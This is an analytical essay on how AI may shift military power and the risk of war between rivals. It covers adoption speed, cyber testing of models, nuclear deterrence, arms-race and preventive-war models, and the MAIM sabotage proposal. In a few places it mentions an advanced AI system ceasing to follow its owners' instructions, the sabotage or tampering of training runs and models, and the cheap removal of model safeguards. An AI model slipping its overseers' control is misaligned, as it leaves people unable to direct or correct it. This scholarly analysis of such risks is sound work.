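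Frontier models are also hard to test, because they do many tasks and developers keep changing them. War on the Rocks cites a benchmark on which frontier models made up answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Officers may attack the wrong target if they rely on such a model too much, and will stop using it if they distrust it. Forces that have few old systems to connect may get through this step sooner. Forces already at war may too, because they tend to accept more risk.

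Doctrine and training change more slowly than software. Pfaff's *Fighting with Data* (2026) argues that AI changes how a headquarters divides its work as well as how fast it works, with staff spending less time assembling information and more time judging it. Commanders might then manage with smaller staffs, which are easier to move and hide, but a headquarters with no spare people copes badly when staff are killed. In small combat units, the difficulty is trusting the machines. RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025) describes soldiers who know each other so well that they can recognise a comrade in the dark by outline and walk. Soldiers will need a lot of practice to know a machine's habits that well.

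The last step is use at scale, where the limits become physical. In Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American campaign against Iran, commanders used Anthropic's Claude, through a targeting system made by Palantir, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. American forces made 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The programme behind the system has since claimed a rate of 5,000 targets a day, nearly fifteen times the average number of strikes. When a staff can list targets that quickly, the limits on the campaign are the supply of aircraft and munitions and the time officers need to check the list.

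Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects an enemy to concentrate on destroying any system that gives the other side a large advantage, so an army using AI would need a constant supply of replacements. China would find it easier to replace drones because it makes most of the world's small ones, while the United States would find it easier to supply the advanced chips.

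### Why the inventor may gain less than others

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz explains differences between armed forces with what he calls adoption capacity. He asks how much money a new way of fighting requires and how much an organisation must change to use it. Few rivals can copy technology that is expensive and has only military uses, such as stealth, so the first country to develop it keeps its lead. Commercial technology spreads faster because companies everywhere want it. In the mid-nineteenth century, every European country got railways, rifles and the telegraph at around the same time. Prussia gained the most at first because its army worked out how to combine them to move and concentrate troops quickly. The others then reorganised to catch up.

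Frontier models have some features of both kinds of technology, because they are expensive to train but easy to copy.

Armed forces also accept some uses of AI more readily than others. An air force run by fighter pilots has less reason to resist software that scans drone video, which threatens no senior officer's career, than pilotless aircraft, which threaten many. Horowitz cites the US military's decision not to keep funding the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself. Even willing organisations can take decades to learn. By 2018 the Chinese navy had been working on carrier operations for twenty years and was only beginning to get good at them, and the Soviet navy had tried for decades and failed. Horowitz concedes that it can be hard to tell how open an organisation is to a technology until it has tried to adopt it, so his theory may explain past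 successes better than it predicts future ones.

Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, makes a related argument about whole economies in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He focuses on diffusion, the spread of a general-purpose technology such as electricity through many industries. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, then one of the most advanced industries, but the United States was better at spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through ordinary factories, partly because it trained many practical engineers. Ding thinks this explains America's rise better than leadership in any single new industry does. If AI follows the same pattern, a country with many competent engineers could gain more from it than the country with the best laboratory.

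By that standard the United States has a weakness. The Cipher Brief cites Stanford's AI Index, which ranks the country 24th in the world for AI adoption, at 28%, compared with 61% in Singapore. But these figures describe the civilian economy, and high adoption alone will not make Singapore a great military power. Diffusion also took decades in Ding's cases, so a war could begin long before it had much effect on either army.

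### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose one country gets a new model six months before its rival, and each then equips its forces with it at a steady rate. The table shows how the value of that lead depends on how long each side takes to do so.

| Leader needs | Follower needs | Share of leader's force equipped when the follower starts | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3 years | one-sixth | The leader stays one-sixth of a force ahead for two and a half years |
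| 3 years | 2 years | one-sixth | The follower draws level after 18 months and finishes six months earlier |
| 6 weeks | 6 weeks | all of it | The leader has already been fully equipped for about four and a half months |
| 6 weeks | 3 years | all of it | The follower needs three more years to catch up |

A short lead in AI matters less when armed forces are slow to field new models, because the follower has many chances to overtake. If the leader takes three years to field a model, a follower six months behind can catch up by working one-fifth faster and finishing in 30 months. If the leader takes six weeks, the same follower would still be more than four months behind even if it fielded its model instantly. The Cipher Brief calls a lead of three to six months "effectively meaningless" for military purposes because armed forces take years to absorb AI. This goes a little too far, since a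 leader keeps a small advantage for a long time if both sides are equally slow.

Slow fielding also leaves armies with old models. Epoch AI has measured frontier models gaining 14 points a year on its index. At that rate, a model that takes an army three years to field will be 42 points below the frontier when it arrives, more than twice the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. An army can avoid this by building the secure network and the connections to its weapons once, then replacing the model whenever a better one appears. Only the first system would take three years, and each later model might take six weeks.

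The Pentagon's requirement to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release assumes this kind of replacement. War on the Rocks warns that 30 days may be too short to learn how a new model fails. If users discover its faults in the field and stop trusting it, they may go back to their old methods, and the military will have gained nothing from adopting it early.

Even a fully equipped force benefits from a short lead only if it fights or makes threats while the lead lasts. A government may not know that it is ahead, or how soon its rival will catch up.

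### Cyber operations, where conversion can be short

A cyber unit already works at computers and needs no new factory, so it can use a model sooner than a tank brigade can. Hacking tests are therefore the AI tests closest to military use. In a July 2026 test by AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack in one of ten attempts.

One success in ten attempts is thin evidence, consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the true rate were 10% and the attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 22 times would have a 90% chance of at least one complete success. Attackers can run many copies of a model, so even an unreliable one could be useful to them. Small improvements in reliability at each step also matter in a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model that managed each one 93% of the time would complete the whole attack about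 10% of the time. At 97% per step, it would succeed 38% of the time.

On a defended network the attempts wouldn't be independent, because the first failure might set off an alarm and lead engineers to close the route that the other 21 attempts needed. Kimi K3 found a way through the simulated network, but a real network may not have one that the model can find. A simulation also can't show whether the attacker could stay hidden for months until a war began, or whether breaking into a network would do much damage to the enemy's armed forces.

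Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that cyber weapons have seldom had broad, lasting effects because attackers have found it hard to predict what an operation will do, work within complicated secrecy rules, and gather enough experts. He expects AI to help mainly with the shortage of experts. An attacker could then run many more operations at once, but might still be unsure what each would achieve. Weisiger points out that Russia had every reason to use its full range of cyber weapons against Ukraine, yet did not disable Ukrainian society. He also doubts that any AI could reliably get into air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks.

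Defenders also benefit from short conversion, because they can use a model to find and fix flaws. Scholars debated whether cyber conflict favours attack or defence long before these models existed. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds that they lean towards attack but have no consensus. Fearon adds that a commander who suspects hidden sabotage in his own systems may hesitate to start any complicated operation. He thinks AI hacking could even slightly discourage war if both sides have such doubts.

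### RAND's four competitions

The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) offers a preliminary assessment of AI's effects on four contests that occur in many kinds of fighting: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence.

Its case for quantity rests on Lanchester's square law, a model of battle from the First World War:

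fighting strength = quality of each unit × (number of units)²

Quality here means how fast one unit destroys enemy units. Numbers count heavily because a larger force has more weapons firing and gives the enemy more targets. In an example from ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won*, 300 advanced autonomous jets fight 950 cheap drones, and each jet is nine times as lethal as a drone. Multiplying quality by the square of the numbers gives the jets a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left.

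RAND estimates that a country could buy 4.7 robotic fighters for the price of one of China's crewed J-20s, or about 1,400 for the price of 300. Under the square law, which multiplies quality by the square of the number of units, the robotic fighters could defeat the 300 jets even if each jet were 22 times as lethal. But the law assumes that every aircraft can reach the battle and find a target. If the aircraft met one at a time, quality would be multiplied only by the number of units, and the 300 jets would win easily, by 2,700 to 950. Cheap drones without the range to cross the Pacific would add nothing to a battle there. RAND still expects expensive, high-quality systems to have important roles.

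AI helps armies find hidden enemy forces by quickly combining information from many sensors. It can also help forces hide by directing decoys, fake radio traffic and movements timed for when no satellite is overhead. RAND expects neither hiders nor finders to win outright, partly because combining sensor data is an NP-hard problem, which means that no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. But such problems often have good approximate solutions, and an army can hit most of an enemy's tanks without a perfect one.

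RAND expects most armies to keep a mixture of central and local control, called mission command, even as they adopt AI. Senior officers set goals and local units decide how to reach them, rather than one computer at headquarters or autonomous swarms making all the decisions. Headquarters and front-line units each know things that the other does not, and faster thinking doesn't remove that difference.

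The findings on cyber conflict are more hopeful for defenders. Attackers currently need only one flaw in millions of lines of code, but AI could help programmers remove many flaws before releasing software. According to Homeland Security Newswire's summary of the report, this is a long-term gain, and attackers will always have some ability to get in. An AI security system is also a new target, and an attacker who takes control of it could gain access to everything it protects.

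The report advises the United States to assume that its opponents will adapt, and not to count on a lasting advantage from being first. An air force can benefit from cheap drones only if it accepts losing many of them, which is an awkward change for one that has spent decades buying small numbers of very expensive aircraft.

### Whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence

A nuclear-armed state can deter an attack as long as some of its weapons would survive a first strike. Submarines and missiles on trucks survive because they are hard to find. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that AI developments could "rupture the balance of power". One version of this fear is that AI could combine sonar, radar, satellite images and intercepted signals well enough to find all of a rival's hidden weapons at once. The attacker could then destroy them together and use missile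 defences against any that survived.

Fearon replies that too many things would have to go right. Suppose an attacker must destroy 20 hidden launchers and has a 95% chance against each. If the chances are independent, it has only a 36% chance of destroying all 20. Even at 99% each, it has nearly one chance in five of missing at least one, and one surviving missile could destroy a city. The chances may not be independent, because a single breakthrough in detection might expose every submarine, but the attack would then depend on that one method, and the defender might need only one good countermeasure. The attacker also can't rehearse against the real target, so even a very capable AI would have little basis for estimating the odds.

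Much of Fearon's argument is about those countermeasures. A worried state can build decoys, move its launchers at random, and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If missile defences improve, it can use missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver bombs without missiles. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part out of concern about American missile defences. If AI made the oceans transparent, the United States could put missile submarines in Lake Superior and Russia could put them in Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters can't follow. A state could even smuggle small nuclear weapons into its rival's territory in advance.

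These measures might preserve deterrence, but some are dangerous. A smuggled bomb could go off by accident or fall into someone else's hands. Fearon accepts that an arms race to restore deterrence would bring risks as well as costs, and that in an intense crisis each side might fear that the other was about to strike first.

His reply assumes forces that are large or well hidden, so it is more convincing for the United States, Russia and China than for a state with a few missiles in known places. Timing is also a difficulty, because a better detection program might take months to develop while a new submarine takes years, although a navy can change its patrol routes or deploy decoys sooner. Weisiger agrees with Fearon that a disarming strike would be irrational as long as hiding nuclear weapons is easier than finding them, but people worried about AI detection think that condition might change.

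If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons limit how much military advantage a country can gain from AI. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade, and AI would not change this. AI could still matter in other conflicts. Fearon thinks better AI targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. If both sides had such AI, he guesses it would favour defenders, because attackers have to expose themselves crossing open ground.

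### Five routes from AGI to national power

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) identifies five ways in which AGI could change the balance of national power between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and political effects at home and abroad. CNAS calls its work "informed speculation". It says that in all five cases, AGI adds to a country's power only if it can do specific valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, which it sometimes will not.

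Economic growth can pay for a larger military, but converting that money into military strength is still slow. Enemies also adapt to new weapons, as drone makers in Ukraine have found with jamming and nets. Fearon doubts that AI propaganda could make most of a population believe whatever the AI's owner wanted, and expects it to leave people more divided and suspicious. Weisiger thinks people who suspect an AI is manipulating them may resist an occupying army harder.

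The last two routes could easily weaken the country that gets AGI first. If its most advanced system stopped following instructions, that country might suffer first and would have to work to regain control. Rapid job losses could turn its voters against the technology while its rival was still catching up. CNAS therefore recommends programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society, alongside its advice on chips and on preparing to steal AGI if China builds it first.

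## When a rival's gain is read as a threat

A government that believes a rival has gained military strength can build up its own forces, try to calm the rival, or attack before the gap grows. Political scientists worked out the reasoning behind these choices with battleships, armies and nuclear weapons in mind. In their models, governments act on what they believe about each other, so a wrong estimate of a rival's AI could be as dangerous as a correct one.

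### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson was a Quaker who had served with an ambulance unit in the First World War. He wanted to understand how two countries could pile up weapons against each other when neither wanted a war, and he described the process with two equations:

dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = bx − ny + h

The armaments of the two countries are x and y, which Richardson usually measured by military spending. The left-hand sides are the rates at which they rise or fall. Each right-hand side has three terms:

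- Fear (ay and bx). Each country arms faster the more weapons the other has, and a and b measure how strongly it reacts.
- Fatigue (mx and ny). Weapons cost money that people want for other things, so a large arsenal slows its own growth.
- Grievance (g and h). These are reasons to arm that would remain even if the rival had no weapons, such as a lost province. A negative value stands for goodwill.

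Armament settles when the three terms cancel out, which for the first country happens at x = (ah + ng) ÷ (mn − ab). If m, n, g and h all equal 1, each country settles at 2 when a and b are both 0.5, and at 10 when they are both 0.9. If a and b are both 1 or more, armament never settles. A little extra fear therefore raises armament most between countries that are already nervous. Increasing a and b from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the level from 2 to 2.5, while increasing them from 0.8 to 0.9 raises it from 5 to 10.

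Overestimating a rival's weapons has the same effect as raising the coefficient a. If a country thinks its rival has 1.8 weapons for every one it really has, a coefficient of 0.5 acts like 0.9. The Admiralty's main forecast in 1909 was too high by a factor of 1.7. If both countries make this mistake, each settles at 10 instead of 2. If only the first makes it, the first settles at about 3.5 and the second at about 2.7. The second country arms more even though it counted correctly, because the first country's extra weapons are real.

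Much AI activity probably belongs in the grievance term, which covers every motive unrelated to the rival's strength. Companies build data centres mainly to make money, and many would build them even if no foreign competitor existed. Two countries with a fear coefficient of 0.5 and other motives worth 5 would each settle at 10, the same level as two countries with a coefficient of 0.9 and other motives worth 1. An observer who sees only the level can't tell these cases apart, but if one country disarmed completely, the other would fall only to 5 in the first case and to 1 in the second. An American official who reads every Chinese data centre as a reaction to the United States will therefore overestimate how much American restraint could achieve.

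Richardson described his equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They do not allow for a government correcting its estimate of a rival's strength, as American agencies did with the missile gap once they had satellite photographs. The equations also leave out the rival's intentions, which a government's best response may depend on.

### The security dilemma

The American political scientist Robert Jervis treated intentions as central to the problem in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). He contrasted two models of a rival's behaviour that lead to opposite responses to the same evidence.

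Suppose a rival has just acquired a powerful new weapon. In the spiral model, the rival is frightened. Threats will frighten it more and make it arm faster, so a sensible government reassures it. In the deterrence model, the rival is ambitious and wants to see how much it can get. Reassurance will look like weakness and invite further demands, so a sensible government stands firm. Supporters of the spiral model usually cite the outbreak of war in 1914, while supporters of the deterrence model cite the failure to stop Hitler in the 1930s.

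Frightened and ambitious states both build weapons, so a new weapon doesn't show which model applies. A government has to judge how likely the rival is to be ambitious and how much damage each mistake would do. If reassuring an ambitious rival would do 10 units of damage and threatening a frightened one would do 6, standing firm is better when the chance that the rival is ambitious is above 6 in 16, or about 38%. Two officials who agree on that chance can still disagree about policy if one mainly fears stumbling into war, as in 1914, and the other mainly fears appeasing an aggressor, as in 1938.

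Jervis thought governments were especially prone to the mistake of assuming that a rival knows their intentions are peaceful. When the rival arms anyway, they conclude that it must be hostile. The rival's leaders may be making the same inference.

This is the psychological side of the security dilemma, in which one state's precautions endanger others. In a 1978 article, *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis explained that how severe the dilemma is at a given time depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether other states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

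| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Others can't tell offensive forces from defensive ones | Very dangerous: a state that wants only safety has to build forces that threaten others | The dilemma remains, but states can become safer without threatening each other much |
| Others can tell them apart | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggressors may still do well | Safest: states can buy defences, and anyone who buys offensive forces reveals a plan to attack |

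A frontier AI model is harder to classify as offensive or defensive than a border fortress, which is easy to recognise as defensive because it can't move. The same model can find a software flaw for an engineer to fix or a spy to exploit, and a data centre looks the same from outside in both cases. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so closely mixed that inspectors could check compliance only by looking into a country's military and commercial secrets.

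Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose making military AI recognisable instead of limiting all AI. Leading states and companies would form a cartel whose members would give military systems verifiable watermarks, distinct hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies might join because governments would pay more for compliant products or shut non-compliant ones out of valuable markets. In Jervis's terms, the cartel would move AI from the top row of the table to the bottom one. It would work better for drones and command systems than for the models inside them, because an army could secretly run an unmarked copy of a civilian model.

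It is also unclear whether AI favours attackers or defenders, since scholars have no consensus on this even for cyber conflict. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, expect small wars to speed up military competition in AI by showing what works in battle. They think this could make a war between great powers more likely, depending partly on whether the new technologies favour offence or defence.

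### Whether AI competition is an arms race

American politicians of both parties compare AI competition with the Cold War arms race, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) notes. Paul Scharre of CNAS rejected the label in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Scholars usually reserve the term for two states rapidly increasing their military spending or forces in response to each other, and military spending on AI was then only a small part of defence budgets. Scharre also stressed that AI is a general-purpose technology, so for an army, adopting it is more like installing computers than building missiles.

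Scharre accepted that AI could create a security dilemma, and he worried that armed forces would cut back on testing for fear of falling behind. He also thought faster machines could speed up fighting until commanders lost control of it. He objected to the arms race label partly because it draws attention to the number of weapons, when poorly tested weapons may be the more serious danger.

Most scholars of the subject seem to agree with him about AI as a whole. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In these works, scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" in favour of "technology race", though they accept that such a race could contain an arms race in military applications. One of the works uses the space race as its model and emphasises prestige, a motive that has little to do with weapons or profit.

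A July 2026 RAND paper describes the AI competition as a pentathlon of separate but related races, including those to develop AGI, turn AI into military power and adopt it across the economy (RAND, 2026). China could be behind in the race to AGI and ahead in another. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* argues that the competition is a marathon to spread AI through society, and contrasts this with the view in national security circles that it is a sprint to AGI which someone will win within a few years.

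Kempkey and colleagues disagree with Scharre about military competition. They argue that arms race dynamics are already observable, that armies are copying AI tools others have tried in battle, and that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are exchanging military knowledge. The two views may be compatible, because Scharre, writing in 2021, applied a test based mainly on spending, while Kempkey and colleagues describe how states react to one another five years later.

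Richardson's equations require only that each side speeds up when the other does, so they can also describe competitors who aren't building weapons. A forum post, *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, argues that rivals are likely to respond in kind to American moves that look hostile, as the Soviet Union did after Hiroshima. If so, a government could start a spiral by treating a commercial rivalry as an arms race. The label also affects how leaders expect the rivalry to end. If they picture a sprint rather than a marathon, they may think they have no time to catch up and that second place will leave them at the winner's mercy.

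### Why a state might attack before it grows weaker

A preventive attack is one that a state makes now because it expects to be weaker later. A pre-emptive attack, by contrast, responds to an attack that seems about to happen. Preventive attacks are puzzling because war is expensive. Two governments that agree about who would win should be able to divide whatever they are disputing in the proportions a war would produce, without fighting.

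Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), explained why states may fail to reach a bargain when power is shifting. The rising state would like to promise that it will not exploit its future strength, but once it is strong, nothing will make it keep the promise. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite Powell's work as the standard demonstration that bargaining can break down in this way even if neither side has secrets.

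For example, suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight in the first period, the winner gets the whole prize in both periods. Each side loses 0.1 by going to war.

1. The declining state has an 80% chance of winning now, so war is worth 2 × 0.8 − 0.1, or 1.5, to it.
2. If it keeps the peace, the most that the rising state can offer it in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1.
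3. In the second period, it gets only what it could expect from fighting then. If its odds are still 80%, that is 0.8 − 0.1, or 0.7. If they have fallen to 10%, it is 0.1 − 0.1, or nothing.
4. Let q be the chance, in its own estimate, that its odds will fall. Peace is then worth at most 1 + 0.7 × (1 − q).
5. War is better if 1.5 exceeds this amount, which happens once q is above about 0.29.

If the fall is certain, the rising state could offer the whole prize now and 0.6 of it later. The declining state would get 1.6 instead of the 1.5 it expects from war, and the rising state would get 0.4 instead of 0.3. Both would prefer this deal to fighting. But when the second period comes, the declining state can no longer gain anything by fighting, so the rising state can keep the 0.6 for itself. The declining state foresees this and attacks.

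The threshold depends on how much war costs and how far the odds would fall:

| Cost of war to each side | Odds fall from 80% to | Declining state attacks if it thinks the chance of the fall is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 29% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 67% |
| 0.6 | 10% | never attacks |
| 0.1 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 60% | never attacks |

In this example, moderate declines do not cause war, and neither do severe declines if fighting would do enough damage. A war between nuclear powers could do each of them harm that far outweighs any prize, which is the main reason to think they would tolerate even a large shift. The bottom rows are reassuring if AI spreads through armies slowly, as some people expect, because a state whose odds of winning fall by a few points a year has little reason to gamble on war.

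A government decides whether to attack based on how likely it thinks a shift is, even if its estimate is wrong. A government that puts the chance at 40% attacks even if the true chance is 5%, while one that puts it at 5% when a shift is certain waits and loses its position. Karl Mueller of RAND makes the same point about AI in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. A first strike that disarms a nuclear power may be technically impossible, but a government might still attack a rival it thinks is about to become capable of one.

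### Power shifts that are hard to see

In Powell's example, the shift simply happens. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro pointed out in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that states usually choose to shift the balance, for example by starting a nuclear weapons programme. If others can see the programme and would attack to stop it, the state has no reason to start it, and there is no war. Preventive war becomes likely when the programme is hard to see, because the state may hope to finish it in secret and a rival may attack on suspicion.

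Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in five states in a certain position has a secret programme. An intelligence service picks up warning signs in 80% of the states that have a programme and 30% of those that don't. Out of 100 such states, 16 with a programme and 24 without one would show warning signs. A government that sees the signs should put the chance of a programme at 16 in 40, or 40%.

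If a programme would certainly produce the shift in Powell's example, the warning signs are enough to prompt an attack, because they raise the government's estimate that a programme exists to 40%, above the 29% threshold. Yet six out of ten such attacks would hit a state with no programme. Imperfect intelligence can also be worse than none, since without the warning signs the government would have stayed at its initial estimate of 20% and kept the peace. Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the 2003 American invasion of Iraq, which had no active nuclear weapons programme.

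States can easily find a rival's large data centres, but its unreleased models are harder to detect. Sarah Kreps, in the same volume as Mueller, thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which states can't tell how close their rivals are. She suggests that a faster and more open race could be safer because it would shorten that period. By Debs and Monteiro's logic, openness would help, but speed might not, because a state with less time to check a suspicion may act on a worse estimate.

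### How likely a preventive attack over AI is

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) is the fullest attempt to apply this theory to AI. Burdette and Demelash worked through three scenarios and judged the absolute probability of war to be low. They also thought a state was more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop someone else from getting one.

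They later revised the paper as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The abstract of the first version compares the two motives for preventive war, while that of the second compares them for preventive attacks, a broader term that can include a limited strike. The conclusions are otherwise the same. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the four variables in the revised framework:

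- the kind of power shift that leaders expect, including how large and lasting it would be
- how well different preventive strategies would work
- how much those strategies would cost
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway, or that it will make excessive demands once it is stronger

On this account, the danger of attack is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will quickly bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and that whoever gets it first will stay ahead. If AI spreads slowly, followers can expect to catch up and have less reason to attack.

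The second and third variables help explain why a state might defend a monopoly more readily than attack one. A country that has AGI could use it to plan an attack on a rival and defend against retaliation, and the rival would be weaker. A country trying to stop the leader would have to attack a stronger opponent, possibly while it still hoped to catch up. The finding should worry American readers more than a forecast of Chinese sabotage would, because on most current measures the United States is more likely than China to get AGI first.

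The estimate also depends on whether a government is considering a war or an attack short of war. In the two-period example, suppose a covert strike has an even chance of preventing the power shift, and the attacker loses only 0.05 by carrying it out. The strike is worthwhile if the attacker thinks the chance of a shift is above 14%, about half the threshold for war. But if the strike also has a one in ten chance of starting a larger conflict, in which the attacker would lose another 1, the threshold rises to 43%. Governments may therefore find sabotage much more tempting than war if they are confident it will not lead to one.

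There is some evidence that beliefs about AGI change what officials would do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the US government after the development of an AGI. Participants who thought that AGI gave its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. People may be bolder in an exercise than in office, but bypassing those procedures in office could remove a chance for someone to question a bad estimate.

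Clark concludes from the RAND research that teaching leaders how powerful AI may become could make them readier to attack, but that keeping them ignorant hardly seems better. The researchers suggest making attacks less effective by spreading AI development across protected data centres, with spares, so that no single strike could stop it.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some analysts would rely on the threat of attack to keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, named after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks), its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start by secretly corrupting a training run and, in the extreme case, bomb data centres. Knowing this, no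 state would try. *Superintelligence Strategy* argued that superpowers are already in roughly this position, and that governments should make it more stable.

Rivals would have a reason to act whether or not the project went well, because the state that built the superintelligence might dominate everyone else if it kept control and might put everyone in danger if it lost control.

The argument depends on several steps, which Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, sets out for the case in which the United States leads and China is the follower. He gives each a rough probability, assuming that the previous steps hold:

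1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States develops superintelligence alone (70%).
2. China attacks American AI development and delays it by at least six months (60%).
3. The United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60%).

Multiplying the probabilities gives about 25% for the whole chain. They are one researcher's guesses, and changing each by ten percentage points would raise the result to 39% or lower it to 15%.

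Delaney notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence. A Chinese government that shares their view might react too late. It might also trust its nuclear weapons to protect it, and Fearon's arguments about hidden launchers give it some reason to.

The second step covers increasingly severe actions: hacking a training run, hiring saboteurs, assassinating researchers, launching missile strikes, and setting off a nuclear explosion high above the United States that would ruin electronics across the country. China would be much less likely to take the more severe ones. States already hack each other routinely, and in March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, but attacking the territory of a nuclear power would be a much larger gamble.

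Delaney also considers the objection that training runs grow gradually, so there is no clear line at which China would have to act. He replies that vague threats can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly which intrusion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably intrude more often if it knew that no intrusion would. Small attacks could also show where China's limits were before anyone used missiles. This reply explains how China might slow the United States better than it explains how the two would avoid accidents, since each side would learn the other's limits by crossing them.

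Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND were among the first critics, in their commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). Mazarr restates their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets on the other's soil without nuclear weapons. He adds that intelligence about a rival's progress would seldom be good enough to justify starting a war. Each side would also have a reason to hurry, because a state that reached superintelligence before the attack came could block it. And if both sides had attacks prepared and were watching for an unclear danger point, a misreading could start a war.

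Mazarr also thinks the analogy with mutual assured destruction fails. Nuclear deterrence was stable because each superpower could retaliate after an attack, so neither gained by going first. MAIM instead depends on each side being ready to go first. Because a state that waited too long would lose its chance, a crisis would push both sides to act on early and doubtful evidence.

Supporters can answer some of these objections. Sabotage doesn't have to destroy every target, because the largest training runs need so much computing that they are concentrated in a few places. Delaney adds that an attacker could tamper with a model, or merely claim to have done so, and leave its owner afraid to use it for military purposes. The intelligence problem is harder to answer. AI Frontiers argues that MAIM depends on states observing one another's progress, and that this is more difficult than its authors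 acknowledge. This is a serious weakness because, in Debs and Monteiro's theory, the threat of attack can be enough to prevent programmes that are easy to see, but when programmes are hard to see, it encourages secrecy and leads to attacks on states that have no programme.

Mazarr also disputes MAIM's assumptions about AI progress. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, at different times in different fields, with years between a discovery and a usable product. There would then be no single moment when one state gained control of the world or when a rival had to attack. In the two-period example, this is like the odds falling from 80% to 60% instead of to 10%. If progress were sudden, his case for calm would be much weaker, although his doubts about whether sabotage would work would remain.

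### Demonstrating restraint

The example suggests that a rising state could also prevent an attack by making its promise believable. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might do this. They worry that a rival might expect America to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to impose its will on all other states and keep doing so. They call using such an advantage to threaten another country's survival "trampling". Restraint would mean convincing rivals that America would not trample them even if it could.

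Two problems make this harder than ordinary diplomacy. First, a penalty that looks large today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made many times richer. In the example, the rising state could gain 0.6 by breaking its promise, so it would need to put more than 0.6 at risk to be believed. If AI made the second-period prize ten times larger and the promised share stayed the same, the state would need to risk more than 6. Second, a president who sincerely intends to be restrained may be out of office by the time the advantage arrives, or may come to want different things once nobody can resist.

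Patell and Guest compare four kinds of costly signal, and most of them do badly on these tests:

- A public promise puts the country's reputation at stake. But American voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and foreign governments may have lost the power to do so.
- A cost paid immediately, whatever happens later, separates peaceful from aggressive states only if the aggressive ones are less willing to pay. Here they may be more willing, because they have more to gain from being left alone until they are strong.
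- A fixed series of future payments fails for the same reason.
- A deposit that the country gets back only if it behaves gives it a direct reason to keep its word. The authors find this more promising, but governments have little experience with it, and the deposit would have to be enormous.

A stronger option is to make trampling impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone who holds a model's parameters can cheaply remove its safeguards. A rival would also have to believe that America had no secret models, which might require tracking most of the country's computing. Even a system that refused to design weapons might discover something in ordinary research that others could turn into a weapon, or help build a successor without the same limits.

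The case for restraint is stronger if rivals are uncertain, as they surely are. Before Beijing feared being trampled, it would have to believe that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, and that the United States would use it to trample China. If Beijing thought each was 70% likely given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be 34%, above the 29% threshold in the example. If American diplomacy and institutional limits lowered only the last figure, from 70% to 50%, the combined chance would fall to about 25%. Partial reassurance could then prevent an attack, even though no single measure on the list would be enough to convince a suspicious rival.

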